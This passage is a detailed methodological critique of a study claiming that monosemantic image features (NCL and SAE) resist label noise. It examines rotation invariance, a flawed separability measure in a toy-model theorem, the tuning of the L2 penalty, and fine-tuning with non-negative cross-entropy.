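Different settings for the clean and noisy runs could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues report training the linear classifier for 50 epochs, but they don't give the optimiser, learning rate or L2 penalty, or describe a search for good values. Their released code has separate configuration files for ordinary, NCL and SAE features, and for clean and noisy labels. Anyone repeating the experiment should compare these files first, because a difference in learning rate could be mistaken for a difference between features.

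Even identical settings would not guarantee a fair comparison, because their effects can depend on the scale of the representation. Suppose every number in a representation is halved. To produce the same scores, the classifier's weights must be twice as large, which makes an L2 penalty on them four times as high. At the same learning rate, each step of gradient descent also changes the scores by only a quarter as much, because halving the features halves both the weight update and its effect on the scores. The classifier therefore learns more slowly and may have memorised fewer label errors after 50 epochs.

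This could matter here because the contrastive loss in these experiments scales all representations to equal length before comparing them, so it doesn't determine the length of the unscaled output. The ReLU and the top-K step both set many values to zero, which may shorten the representation. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of the gain comes from length.

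### Purer dimensions on correctly classified photographs

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direct link between monosemanticity and correct predictions. They compared boathouses and jeans, the most and least accurate classes for a classifier trained on ImageNet-100 with 90% label noise. For each class, they found the dimension with the largest weight and looked at the photographs that activated it most. The photographs for boathouses all had the same label, while those for jeans came from several classes.

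They then extended the comparison to all test photographs, computing the semantic consistency of the dimension with the highest activation for each one. On ImageNet-100, the average was about 22% for correctly classified photographs and about 15% for misclassified ones. The difference was similar on CIFAR-100.

These percentages almost certainly come from an NCL network. In an ordinary network, nearly every dimension is active on every photograph, so all of them would score about 1%. The comparison is therefore between photographs within one monosemantic network, so it doesn't show how monosemantic features compare with polysemantic ones.

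Within one network, some classes are easier to recognise than others. Boathouses tend to look alike and stand beside water, while jeans appear on all kinds of people in all kinds of places. A visually distinctive class is more likely to get its own dimension in pretraining, and a classifier is also more likely to recognise it. The purity of a class's dimension would therefore correlate with the classifier's accuracy on that class even if purity had no effect on accuracy.

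The correlation comes partly from the measure itself. A dimension with high semantic consistency carries information about a class, so we would expect a photograph to be easier to classify when such a dimension is its strongest. The same would probably be true of a classifier trained on clean labels. Linking the finding to label noise would require showing that the difference between correct and wrong predictions grows as the noise increases, but Zhang and colleagues report it only for 90% noise.

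### Rotating the features

A rotation can separate the effect of monosemantic dimensions from the effect of everything else about a representation. It turns all representations together and keeps every length and every angle between them. The dimensions, however, become mixtures of the old ones.An ordinary linear classifier makes the same predictions before and after the rotation. To see why, let *w* be the list of weights for one class and *x*ᵢ the representation of training photograph *i*. Gradient descent starts from *w* = 0 and repeats the step

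*w* ← *w* − *s*(Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + λ*w*)

where *s* is the step size, λ is the strength of the L2 penalty (zero if there is none), and *c*ᵢ is the error on photograph *i*, that is, the predicted probability of the class minus 1 if the photograph has that label and minus 0 otherwise. The error depends on the representation only through the scores *w*·*x*ᵢ of the different classes. Now replace every *x*ᵢ by its rotated version *Rx*ᵢ:

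1. If the weights are *Rw* instead of *w*, the scores are unchanged, because (*Rw*)·(*Rx*ᵢ) = *w*·*x*ᵢ, and so the errors *c*ᵢ are unchanged too.
2. The next weights are *Rw* − *s*(Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*Rx*ᵢ + λ*Rw*) = *R*[*w* − *s*(Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + λ*w*)], which is again the rotated version of what they would have been.

The weights start at zero, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the weights learned with and without the rotation are equal up to that rotation at the start and remain so at every step. A new photograph gets the same score with or without the rotation.

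Suppose a classifier should give dogs positive scores and violins negative scores, and its training data has a dog at (1, 0) and a violin at (0, 1). The first training step, with step size 1, gives the weights 0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), and the dog scores 0.5. Rotating the data by 45 degrees moves the dog to (0.71, 0.71) and the violin to (−0.71, 0.71). The first step then gives the weights (0.71, 0), and the dog scores 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 again. The classifier now relies on a single polysemantic dimension, positive for dogs and negative for violins, and does exactly as well as before.

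*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for logistic regression trained from zero by gradient descent in very small steps, including when training stops early. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that an L2 penalty preserves this invariance. The argument also holds with momentum and with small batches, as long as the batches are the same. If the weights start from small random values instead, it holds on average, provided that all directions are equally likely.

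If the 2,048 dimensions of the NCL network trained on ImageNet-100 were randomly rotated, each new dimension would be a blend of all the old ones and almost never exactly zero, so semantic consistency would fall from 12.3% to about 1%. A classifier trained on the rotated features by gradient descent, with the same noisy labels, would still reach 48.1% accuracy. Rotating the ordinary representation to align its dimensions with concepts as well as possible would make it easier to interpret, but accuracy at 90% noise would stay at 34.5%.

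For such a classifier, all 13.6 points must therefore come from something that a rotation leaves unchanged, not from the alignment of dimensions with concepts.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

The main candidate explanation is the geometry of the representation, meaning the distances and angles between photographs' feature vectors, which NCL and the SAE both change. NCL's ReLU prevents negative dot products between these vectors, and training pushes the dot products of unrelated photographs towards zero. The SAE's top-K step removes the weaker activations from each vector. Either change could bring photographs of the same class closer together or reduce the variation that a classifier can use to memorise wrong labels.

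Earlier explanations of why self-supervised features resist label noise are also geometric. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (2022) bases its proof on the singular value decomposition of the table of all representations. Singular values measure how much the representations vary along a set of perpendicular directions, and rotating the representations doesn't change them. In *Uniform Noise Distribution and Compact Clusters*, Xu and colleagues attribute the resistance to photographs of the same class forming tight groups that are far apart. Neither explanation requires a dimension to correspond to a concept.

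Training for monosemantic features could still help indirectly, by producing good geometry. A network that gives unrelated concepts separate dimensions also gives them perpendicular directions, which survive a rotation and so could make the classifier more robust. That would support a claim about superposition, which concerns overlap between directions. Semantic consistency would then be a sign of good geometry, and an equally good representation could score only 1% on it.

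### Classifiers that depend on the dimensions

The argument fails for classifiers that treat the dimensions one by one, such as those with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. In the example with the dog and the violin, the L2 penalty is 0.5 both before the rotation (0.5² + 0.5²) and after it (0.71²). The L1 penalty falls from 1 to 0.71, so the rotation does affect what the classifier learns. Here the L1 penalty favours the polysemantic dimension, because the task is to tell dogs from violins and one rotated dimension is enough to do that. If the task were to tell dogs from everything else, the penalty would favour a dimension for dogs alone.

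The optimiser can have a similar effect. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight according to the gradients that weight has received, so a rotation changes the course of training. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread before training has the same effect. The argument still applies to stochastic gradient descent without such rescaling, which is a common choice for linear probes. If the released configuration files specify Adam, the alignment of dimensions could have helped or hurt.

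When only a few dimensions matter, classifiers that exploit this can need far less data. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) showed that logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant dimensions. For any classifier unaffected by rotating the inputs, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the number of examples needed grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant dimensions in the worst case.

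Ghosh and colleagues found a similar difference when there are more examples than dimensions. In their setting, each example has one label, drawn at random with a probability that depends on only *s* of the *d* dimensions. Training on the probabilities themselves could recover the true weights exactly. With random labels, any rotation-invariant method has an excess loss at least of order (*d* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. A method that represents each weight as the product of two trained numbers achieves an excess loss of order *s* log *d*/*n*. For *d* = 2,048 and *s* = 10, the numerators are 2,047 and 76, a ratio of about 27. The formulas leave out constant factors that could change this ratio a lot.

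The gap arises because a rotation-invariant method performs equally well whichever way the true weights point, so it gains nothing when they involve only a few dimensions. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) makes the more general point that such a method can't efficiently exploit properties that rotations destroy, such as sparsity.

Monosemantic dimensions could thus help with learning from noisy labels, but mainly with an L1 penalty or a similar method. If NCL features did better than a rotated copy of themselves under an L1 penalty, that would be direct evidence that alignment helps. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a test.

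Ghosh and colleagues also assume that inputs vary equally in all directions. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an ordinary classifier with a well-chosen L2 penalty can take advantage of this difference.

### What a tuned L2 penalty achieves

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured how much of the damage from label noise can be undone by better regularisation. Neither of them wrote any of the NCL papers, and they used only ordinary features. They froze three image networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with 512 dimensions each, and EfficientNet-B0, with 1,280. They then trained linear classifiers on each network's features, using 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, some of them mislabelled.

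Their main tool was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. It doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels don't affect it. Keeping all the directions only centres and rotates the representation, which, as Wang and Zhang note, makes no substantive difference to a linear classifier. Keeping only the first few gives the classifier fewer inputs, so it is less able to overfit.

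Keeping all or nearly all directions worked best with clean labels, but dropping most of them worked much better with noisy labels. On EfficientNet-B0 with 40% noise, accuracy was 49.0% with all 1,280 directions and 85.0% with about 60, not far below the 88.8% for clean labels. Accuracy also rose from 64.0% to 76.7% on ResNet-18 and from 60.4% to 73.2% on VGG-16.

The discarded directions contained little information about the classes. In all three networks, the first 40 directions accounted for at least 98.5% of the differences between class averages. The discarded directions mostly gave the classifier more ways to fit wrong labels. On ResNet-18 with 40% noise, accuracy on the training labels and on the test labels differed by 21.7 points with all directions and by 4.1 points with the first 40.

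When Wang and Zhang projected the representations onto random directions instead, they still obtained roughly 40% to 75% of the improvement. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the classifier fewer inputs rather than from the choice of directions. A sparse code might help in a similar way, whatever its units respond to.

These accuracies are somewhat inflated because Wang and Zhang chose the best number of directions using the test results. In a second experiment, they trained on 4,000 photographs with noisy labels and used another 1,000 with clean labels to choose the settings. They also tried the simplest remedy, keeping all directions and tuning the strength of the L2 penalty.

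| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Noise | Default L2 penalty | PCA, default penalty | Tuned L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1 | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2 | 71.7 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |

The tuned L2 penalty was best in all six cases. It also beat PCA combined with a tuned penalty by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Wang and Zhang therefore recommend using PCA only to diagnose overfitting, and tuning an ordinary L2 penalty to reduce it when clean validation data are available.

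Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by 8.4 to 35.7 points over the default. At 40% noise, every gain was larger than NCL's 13.6-point gain at 90% noise on ImageNet-100. A badly chosen penalty can therefore lower an ordinary representation's accuracy by more than the difference that Zhang and colleagues attribute to monosemanticity.

This doesn't prove that tuning would close the gap in the experiment with NCL and SAE features. Wang and Zhang tested neither kind of feature, and their networks had learned from labelled photographs, not by contrastive learning. They also used small training sets and, for the main results, only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, again with 5,000 training photographs, dropping directions didn't help at 20% noise but added 1.7 points at 40%, 4.3 at 60% and 4.6 at 80%. They report tuned L2 penalties only for CIFAR-10, so the effect of tuning with 100 classes is unclear.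 Tuning might also improve the classifiers on NCL and SAE features. Those classifiers lost less accuracy to the noise and so have less to regain, so the gap would probably shrink but might not close.

Tuning the penalty doesn't require clean labels if the noise is symmetric. At 90% noise with 100 classes, a correct prediction matches the noisy label 10% of the time and a wrong one 0.9% of the time. A classifier with true accuracy *A* therefore has an agreement rate of 0.1*A* + 0.009(1 − *A*) with held-out noisy labels. This rate rises with *A*, so the penalty that gives the highest agreement also gives the highest accuracy, apart from random error. An accuracy of 34.5% would give 4.0% agreement, and 48.1% would give 5.3%. With 10,000 held-out photographs, the random error in each agreement rate would be about 0.2 points.

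## Checking the toy-model explanation

Zhang and colleagues also offered a theory of why monosemantic features resist wrong labels. They argue that such features separate the classes better, so a classifier is less likely to overfit to noise. Their evidence is a simulation and a theorem, both based on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In the simulation, monosemantic features perform better when most labels are wrong, but the description omits details needed to interpret the result. The theorem favors monosemantic features only because it uses an unusual measure of separation. The best possible classifier is more accurate with the polysemantic feature at every noise rate the theorem covers.

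### Forty concepts in twenty dimensions

In the simulation, an input consists of 40 concepts. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A network compresses the 40 values into 20 dimensions, and a linear classifier must then name the largest concept, which makes 40 classes. The monosemantic network stores 20 concepts in a dimension each and drops the rest. The polysemantic network stores more than 20, so some have to share dimensions. Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies:

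| Accuracy (%) | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 50 | 58 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 31 | 26 |
| Random noise added to test inputs | 19 | 16 |

The monosemantic network can't get much more than 50% accuracy. Its classifier picks the largest of the 20 stored concepts, which is correct when the largest of all 40 is a stored one, and that happens half the time. When all the stored concepts are weak, guessing a missing concept is more likely to be correct, but with 20 to choose from, this is true for only about 5% of inputs and raises the limit to just 50.1%. On clean data, the monosemantic classifier is therefore already about as good as it can be, and the polysemantic one is better because its features contain some information about the other concepts.

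The 58% is harder to explain. The theorem assumes that polysemantic features are antipodal pairs, in which two concepts share a dimension with opposite signs. With 20 such pairs, the best classifier finds the pair with the largest difference, positive or negative, and predicts the stronger concept in it. This always works when the largest concept's partner is zero, which happens about 20% of the time. When the partner is active, it reduces the difference, and another pair usually has a larger one. Those cases add only about 9 percentage points, so antipodal pairs could reach about 30%, far below the reported 58%. The simulated features must have had a different structure from the one in the theorem.

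The described network is also an odd choice for producing superposition. It is linear, and Elhage and colleagues showed that a linear network never gains from representing more concepts than it has dimensions. In their experiments, superposition required a ReLU and concepts that are usually absent, whereas the concepts here are present 80% of the time. The 0.2 may actually have been the probability that a concept is present. Antipodal pairs could then reach about 85%, and 58% would be plausible for an imperfectly trained network. The instructions in Zhang and colleagues' code repository cover only the image experiments, so they neither confirm this nor rule it out.

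Even if the accuracies are right, they don't isolate the effect of monosemanticity, because the two networks store different information. A fairer control would rotate the 20 stored concepts. This would make every dimension polysemantic without changing an ordinary linear classifier's accuracy, as with the image features.

The drop in accuracy at 90% noise must come from limited training data or imperfect training. As with the image labels, this much noise doesn't change which classifier is best, because with 40 classes that happens only above 97.5% noise. A training method that found the best classifier would therefore still reach 50% and 58% accuracy with enough examples. The size of the drop depends on the number of training examples, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

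### The theorem

The theorem reduces the problem to two concepts and one dimension. Each concept, *x*₁ or *x*₂, is again zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂ and 0 otherwise. Both concepts are zero in 4% of examples, which are therefore in class 0. The other 96% split evenly between the classes, so 48% of all examples are in class 1 and 52% are in class 0. The monosemantic feature is *x*₁ and the polysemantic one is *x*₁ − *x*₂.

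To compare them, Zhang and colleagues define the separability of a feature as

*J* = Δμ/(σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the feature's averages in the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within each class. A high *J* is supposed to mean that a linear classifier can easily tell the classes apart. Their formulas give the following values for clean labels:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
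|---|---|---|
| Average in class 0 | 0.2051 | −0.3590 |
| Average in class 1 | 0.6111 | 0.3889 |
| Δμ | 0.4060 | 0.7479 |
| σ₀ | 0.2459 | 0.2762 |
| σ₁ | 0.2664 | 0.2664 |
| *J* | 6.20 | 10.16 |

Without label noise, the polysemantic feature has the higher *J*, as expected when the label depends on both concepts. According to the theorem, noise reduces the polysemantic feature's *J* by a larger proportion, and the monosemantic feature overtakes it at a noise rate of 25%.

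At 40% noise, 0.6 × 48% = 28.8% of all examples belong to class 1 and keep that label, while 0.4 × 52% = 20.8% belong to class 0 but get the label 1. Class 1 therefore makes up 58.1% of the examples labelled 1 and, by the same calculation, 38.1% of those labelled 0. The distance between the averages shrinks to 0.581 − 0.381 = 0.200 of its former value, leaving a distance of 0.081 for *x*₁ and 0.149 for *x*₁ − *x*₂.

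The spread within each labelled group grows, because each group now mixes both classes. If a share *a* of a group belongs to class 1, the group's variance is

(1 − *a*)σ₀² + *a*σ₁² + *a*(1 − *a*)Δμ²

For *x*₁, this gives variances of 0.103 for the group labelled 0 and 0.107 for the group labelled 1. For *x*₁ − *x*₂, the variances are 0.206 and 0.209. Dividing each distance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives *J* = 0.77 for *x*₁ and 0.72 for *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the order has reversed.

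The paper's variance formula mistakenly weights class 1 by 1 + 0.2² instead of 1 − 0.2², so the shares of the two classes add up to more than 1. With the correct weights, the crossover is at 24.3%, close enough to the published 25% that the error doesn't matter.

### Why *J* is a poor measure

The problem is that *J* depends on the feature's units. Doubling every value of a feature doubles Δμ and both standard deviations. The numerator of *J* then doubles and the denominator quadruples, so *J* falls by half. Doubling *x*₁ − *x*₂ would lower its *J* on clean labels from 10.16 to 5.08, below the 6.20 of *x*₁. Yet a linear classifier could make the same predictions as before by halving its weight on that feature.

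The crossover at about 25% results from this dependence. The variance of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is twice that of *x*₁ because it combines two independent concepts. Dividing *x*₁ − *x*₂ by √2 gives both features the same overall variance. At 40% noise, this raises the *J* of the combined feature from 0.72 to 1.02, and the monosemantic feature no longer overtakes it.

Zhang and colleagues say that they borrowed the idea behind *J* from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher's criterion is usually written as

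*F* = Δμ²/(σ₀² + σ₁²)

Rescaling a feature multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so *F* doesn't change. On clean labels, *F* is 0.4060²/(0.0605 + 0.0710) = 1.25 for *x*₁ and 0.7479²/(0.0763 + 0.0710) = 3.80 for *x*₁ − *x*₂. At 40% noise, the values are 0.031 and 0.054, so the polysemantic feature still has the higher *F*.

The polysemantic feature has a higher *F* than the monosemantic feature *x*₁ at every noise rate below 50%. Its Δμ² is 3.4 times as large, and noise shrinks both features' Δμ² by the same factor, so its numerator in *F* stays 3.4 times as large. The monosemantic feature could match it only if the polysemantic feature's denominator were also 3.4 times as large. The part of the denominator that comes from mixing the classes is 3.4 times as large, but the original variances within the classes are at most 1.26 times as large, so the total is less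 than 3.4 times as large.

The companion theorem on noisy inputs has the same flaw. It states that when independent noise is added to *x*₁ and *x*₂, *x*₁ has the higher *J* once the noise's standard deviation reaches 0.55. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ receives noise from both concepts, its noise variance is twice that of *x*₁. But its Δμ² is 3.4 times as high, so the extra noise doesn't outweigh the stronger signal. At the supposed crossover, *F* is 0.22 for *x*₁ and 0.41 for *x*₁ − *x*₂.

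### Counting the errors directly

A linear classifier on a single feature is a threshold, so its best accuracy can replace any measure of separability. The label is 1 exactly when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is above zero, so a threshold of zero on the polysemantic feature classifies every example correctly.

No threshold on *x*₁ can do that, because *x*₁ contains no information about *x*₂. If *x*₁ has some positive value *t*, the label is 1 when *x*₂ is smaller, which has probability 0.2 + 0.8*t*. This exceeds one half when *t* is above 0.375, so 0.375 is the best threshold. Two kinds of error remain:

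- *x*₁ is above the threshold but *x*₂ is at least as large. The probability is 0.32(1 − *t*)², or 12.5% for *t* = 0.375.
- *x*₁ is at or below the threshold but still larger than *x*₂. The probability is 0.16*t* + 0.32*t*², or 10.5%.

In total, the best classifier on the monosemantic feature is wrong 23% of the time.

Label noise doesn't change either threshold. At a noise rate η, a classifier that is wrong on a share *e* of the clean labels disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)*e* of the noisy ones. For any η below 0.5, this share is lowest when *e* is lowest. At 40% noise, the polysemantic classifier disagrees with 40% of the noisy labels and the monosemantic one with 44.6%, but their accuracy on clean test labels is still 100% and 77%.

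The problem with the theorem remains even if a real training method misses the best threshold. Least squares, for example, fits a straight line to the labels and predicts class 1 where the line is above one half. With unlimited data, it sets the threshold at 0.421 for *x*₁ and 0.023 for *x*₁ − *x*₂, giving accuracies of 76.9% and 98.2%. Symmetric noise flattens the line but doesn't move the point where it crosses one half, so these accuracies are also the same at every noise rate below 50%.

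| | *x*₁, clean | *x*₁ − *x*₂, clean | *x*₁, 40% noise | *x*₁ − *x*₂, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *J* | 6.20 | 10.16 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| *J* at equal spread | 6.20 | 14.37 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Fisher's *F* | 1.25 | 3.80 | 0.031 | 0.054 |
| Accuracy of best threshold | 77% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The polysemantic feature does better here because the task suits it. If the label were instead 1 whenever *x*₁ exceeded 0.5, a threshold on *x*₁ would be perfect, while the best threshold on *x*₁ − *x*₂, at 0.25, would be wrong 22% of the time. Noise wouldn't change which feature does better in that case either. With enough data, how well a feature does depends on whether it contains the information the task requires.

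### The larger proportional loss

One part of the theorem still holds under the new measure. At 40% noise, the polysemantic feature *x*₁ − *x*₂ loses proportionally more than *x*₁, keeping 1.4% of its original *F* compared with 2.5%.

But this is weak evidence about robustness, because it depends on using *F* rather than another measure that is equally unaffected by rescaling. One such measure is the squared correlation between feature and label, which is the share of the variation in the labels that a straight line can explain. Between clean labels and 40% noise, it falls from 0.386 to 0.015 for *x*₁ and from 0.654 to 0.026 for *x*₁ − *x*₂. Both fall to 4.0% of their original value, and the same factor applies to any feature because it depends only on the noise rate and the class sizes.

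*F* falls by a larger proportion for the polysemantic feature, which is the better one, because *F* roughly tracks the ratio of explained to unexplained variation. This ratio has no upper limit, so it exaggerates differences between features that explain a lot. On clean labels, the ratios are 0.63 and 1.89, a factor of 3. At 40% noise, the features explain hardly any variation, so the ratios nearly equal the squared correlations, which differ by a factor of 1.7.

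### What a theory of overfitting would need

Zhang and colleagues call their theory a "preliminary step" and hope it will inspire analyses of more realistic situations, such as fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that it has no training set. Its averages and variances are taken over an unlimited supply of examples, so it cannot model overfitting, which is the mechanism they propose and the most likely reason their image classifiers lost accuracy.

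Adding a small training set to the two-concept problem wouldn't be enough. A threshold classifier learns only a weight and an offset, so it has little capacity to memorise wrong labels. The stronger feature, *x*₁ − *x*₂, would also be easier to detect. The number of examples needed to put the estimated weight about two standard errors from zero is roughly 4 divided by the feature's squared correlation with the noisy labels. At 40% noise, that is about 150 examples for *x*₁ − *x*₂ and 260 for *x*₁.

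A useful theory would have to include many dimensions, a limited number of examples and a specific training method, and predict accuracy on clean test labels. It could build on earlier work by Henighan and colleagues. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, mentions that they extended the toy models of superposition to simple cases of memorisation.

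Such a theory would also have to put the features on the same scale. In least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ, the capacity to fit chance patterns depends on the effective number of dimensions. This is the sum of *v*/(*v* + λ) over the perpendicular directions of the representation, where *v* is the variance in each direction. Twenty independent features like *x*₁ have a variance of 0.107 each, and twenty like *x*₁ − *x*₂ have 0.213 each. With λ = 0.1, the effective number of dimensions is 10.3 for the monosemantic features and 13.6 for the polysemantic ones. The polysemantic classifier would therefore fit more of the wrong labels, but doubling its penalty to 0.2 would reduce its effective number of dimensions to 10.3 as well. Without this adjustment, a difference in scale could look like a benefit of monosemanticity, as it does with *J*.

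## Fine-tuning image models on few or mislabelled examples

Fine-tuning trains the whole network, so it can change what each dimension responds to. Monosemanticity can therefore affect accuracy in a way it can't when an ordinary linear classifier is trained on frozen features. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned networks with non-negative cross-entropy (NCE), a loss that ignores negative feature values. On ImageNet-100, NCE improved accuracy over the ordinary loss by up to 3.7 points with small training sets and up to 13.5 points with wrong labels. It also reduced overfitting, but they didn't compare it with other methods that do the same. Another group made such a comparison for a related method and found that a penalty that doesn't use concepts worked almost as well.

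### A ReLU before the classifier

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the labelled class a high probability. For a photograph *x* with label *y*, representation *f*(*x*) and one list of weights *w*_c per class, the loss is

−log [ exp(*f*(*x*)·*w*_y) / Σ_c exp(*f*(*x*)·*w*_c) ]

NCE replaces *f*(*x*) with ReLU(*f*(*x*)), so the classifier sees zeros in place of negative values.

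This also changes what the network learns from each photograph. The error for class *c*, written *e*_c, is the predicted probability of *c*, minus 1 if *c* is the label. A training step of size *s* changes the weights of class *c* by −*s* *e*_c ReLU(*f*(*x*)). The gradient passed back to dimension *j* of the representation is Σ_c *e*_c *w*_cj if *f*_j(*x*) is positive and zero otherwise. A photograph therefore changes the classifier's weights only for the dimensions that are active on it, and only those dimensions pass a gradient back to the rest of the network.

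Suppose a photograph of a dog is mislabelled "violin". Its representation is (2, −1), and the classifier gives "violin" a probability of 0.1. The error is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so with a step size of 1, the ordinary loss adds 0.9 × (2, −1) = (1.8, −0.9) to the violin weights. NCE replaces the −1 with 0, so it adds 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0). The wrong label changes the first weight as much as before but no longer changes the second. If most dimensions are zero for each photograph, the classifier has far fewer weights it can use to memorise that photograph.

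With a ReLU, though, a dimension that is zero for every photograph gets no gradient, so it may never become active again. For NCL pretraining, Wang and colleagues kept the ReLU's output but computed the gradients from GELU, a similar function that lets some gradient through for negative inputs. This did better than a plain ReLU on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worse on ImageNet-100.

### Why a rotation now matters

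Rotating frozen features doesn't change the predictions of an ordinary linear classifier unless a ReLU follows the rotation. If a dog's features are (1, 0) and a violin's are (0, 1), rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose dot product is still 0. The ReLU then turns the violin's features into (0, 0.71), which raises the dot product to 0.5. This changes the classifier's scores and the gradients that flow back into the network. Training can therefore produce different distances and angles between photographs depending on how concepts line up with the dimensions.

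Any benefit of alignment must arise while the network is training, because rotating the finished network's output after the ReLU would make no difference to a new linear classifier. Aligned dimensions could therefore improve accuracy in fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

### Which numbers the ReLU acts on

The published description of NCE is not enough to repeat the experiment. A standard ResNet-18 already ends in a ReLU followed by averaging over image positions, so its output is never negative and a second ReLU would do nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier that follows the backbone, and their formula applies the ReLU only to the representation. As described, NCE would be identical to the ordinary loss. Their results for the two differ, so the NCE runs must have included something else.

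They may have kept the projector, whose output can be negative. They may also have forced the classifier's weights to be non-negative, as Wang and colleagues did when they introduced NCE. With non-negative weights, no dimension can count as evidence against a class, so a dimension for dogs can't lower the score for "violin". This limits the classifier and pushes the network towards dimensions that only one class activates.

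Either possibility could affect accuracy, as Wang and colleagues' own results on the full ImageNet-100 training set show:

| Accuracy (%) | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| NCE | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Ordinary loss, with projector | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| NCE, with projector | 79.2 | 82.0 |

In fine-tuning, adding a projector and keeping the ordinary loss raised accuracy by 2.5 points, while NCE alone raised it by 1.6. A fair test of NCE therefore needs the same layers in the runs with and without it. If the ResNet-18 was the standard one, its representation was already non-negative, so the ReLU changed nothing and the 1.6 points came from the non-negative weights.

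A fair comparison of the two losses also needs to start from the same pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues' article describes fine-tuning contrastively pretrained networks with both losses, but their code repository has separate fine-tuning configurations for ordinary, NCL and SAE features. If the NCE runs started from NCL networks, part of the gain could come from pretraining. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, NCL pretraining alone added 1.9 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-100.

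### Smaller training sets

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on random subsets of ImageNet-100:

| Share of training set | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy, ordinary (%) | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Training accuracy, NCE (%) | 83.6 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Validation accuracy, ordinary (%) | 49.2 | 60.8 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| Validation accuracy, NCE (%) | 52.9 | 62.8 | 73.9 | 76.1 |

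NCE's lead on validation photographs grew from 0.5 points with all the data to 3.7 points with a tenth of it (3.9 in the article's introduction). The article gives no margins of error for these runs. With 5,000 validation photographs, 50 per class, chance in the choice of photographs accounts for a difference of at most about one point. That could explain the lead with all the data, but the lead with a tenth of it is well beyond that range.

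They call this few-shot fine-tuning, but ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so even the smallest subset has about 130 per class. Few-shot experiments usually use 1 to 16. With that few, many NCE dimensions might be active on only one or two training photographs, leaving the classifier little data to learn their weights from. A new test is therefore needed before extending the results to that setting.

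NCE's advantage in accuracy points is largest on the smallest subset, but only because each extra photograph raises accuracy more there. Going from 10% to 20% of the training set raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 11.6 points. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of photographs between those sizes, NCE's 3.7-point gain at 10% equals the gain from 3.7/11.6 = 0.32 of a doubling, or 25% more photographs. The same calculation gives 17% more at the 20% subset and 41% more at the 50% subset.

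The ordinary baseline also seems weak. With all the data it reached 75.6%, 3.0 points below Wang and colleagues' result for the same loss, architecture and dataset, and slightly below their network trained from scratch. They fine-tuned for 50 epochs instead of 100. The 3.0-point gap between the two baselines is nearly as large as NCE's best gain with small training sets.

### Wrong labels

Fine-tuning with symmetric label noise gave larger gains:

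| Noise rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (%) | 75.6 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 15.3 |
| NCE (%) | 76.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 28.3 |
| Gain (points) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the largest gain was 11.9 points, but the values in their figure give 13.5, and no noise rate in the figure gives 11.9. NCE helped either way, though anyone quoting the result should say which number they are using. They also write that the gains keep growing with the noise rate, but in the figure the gains stay at around 5 points from 30% to 70% noise and then jump.

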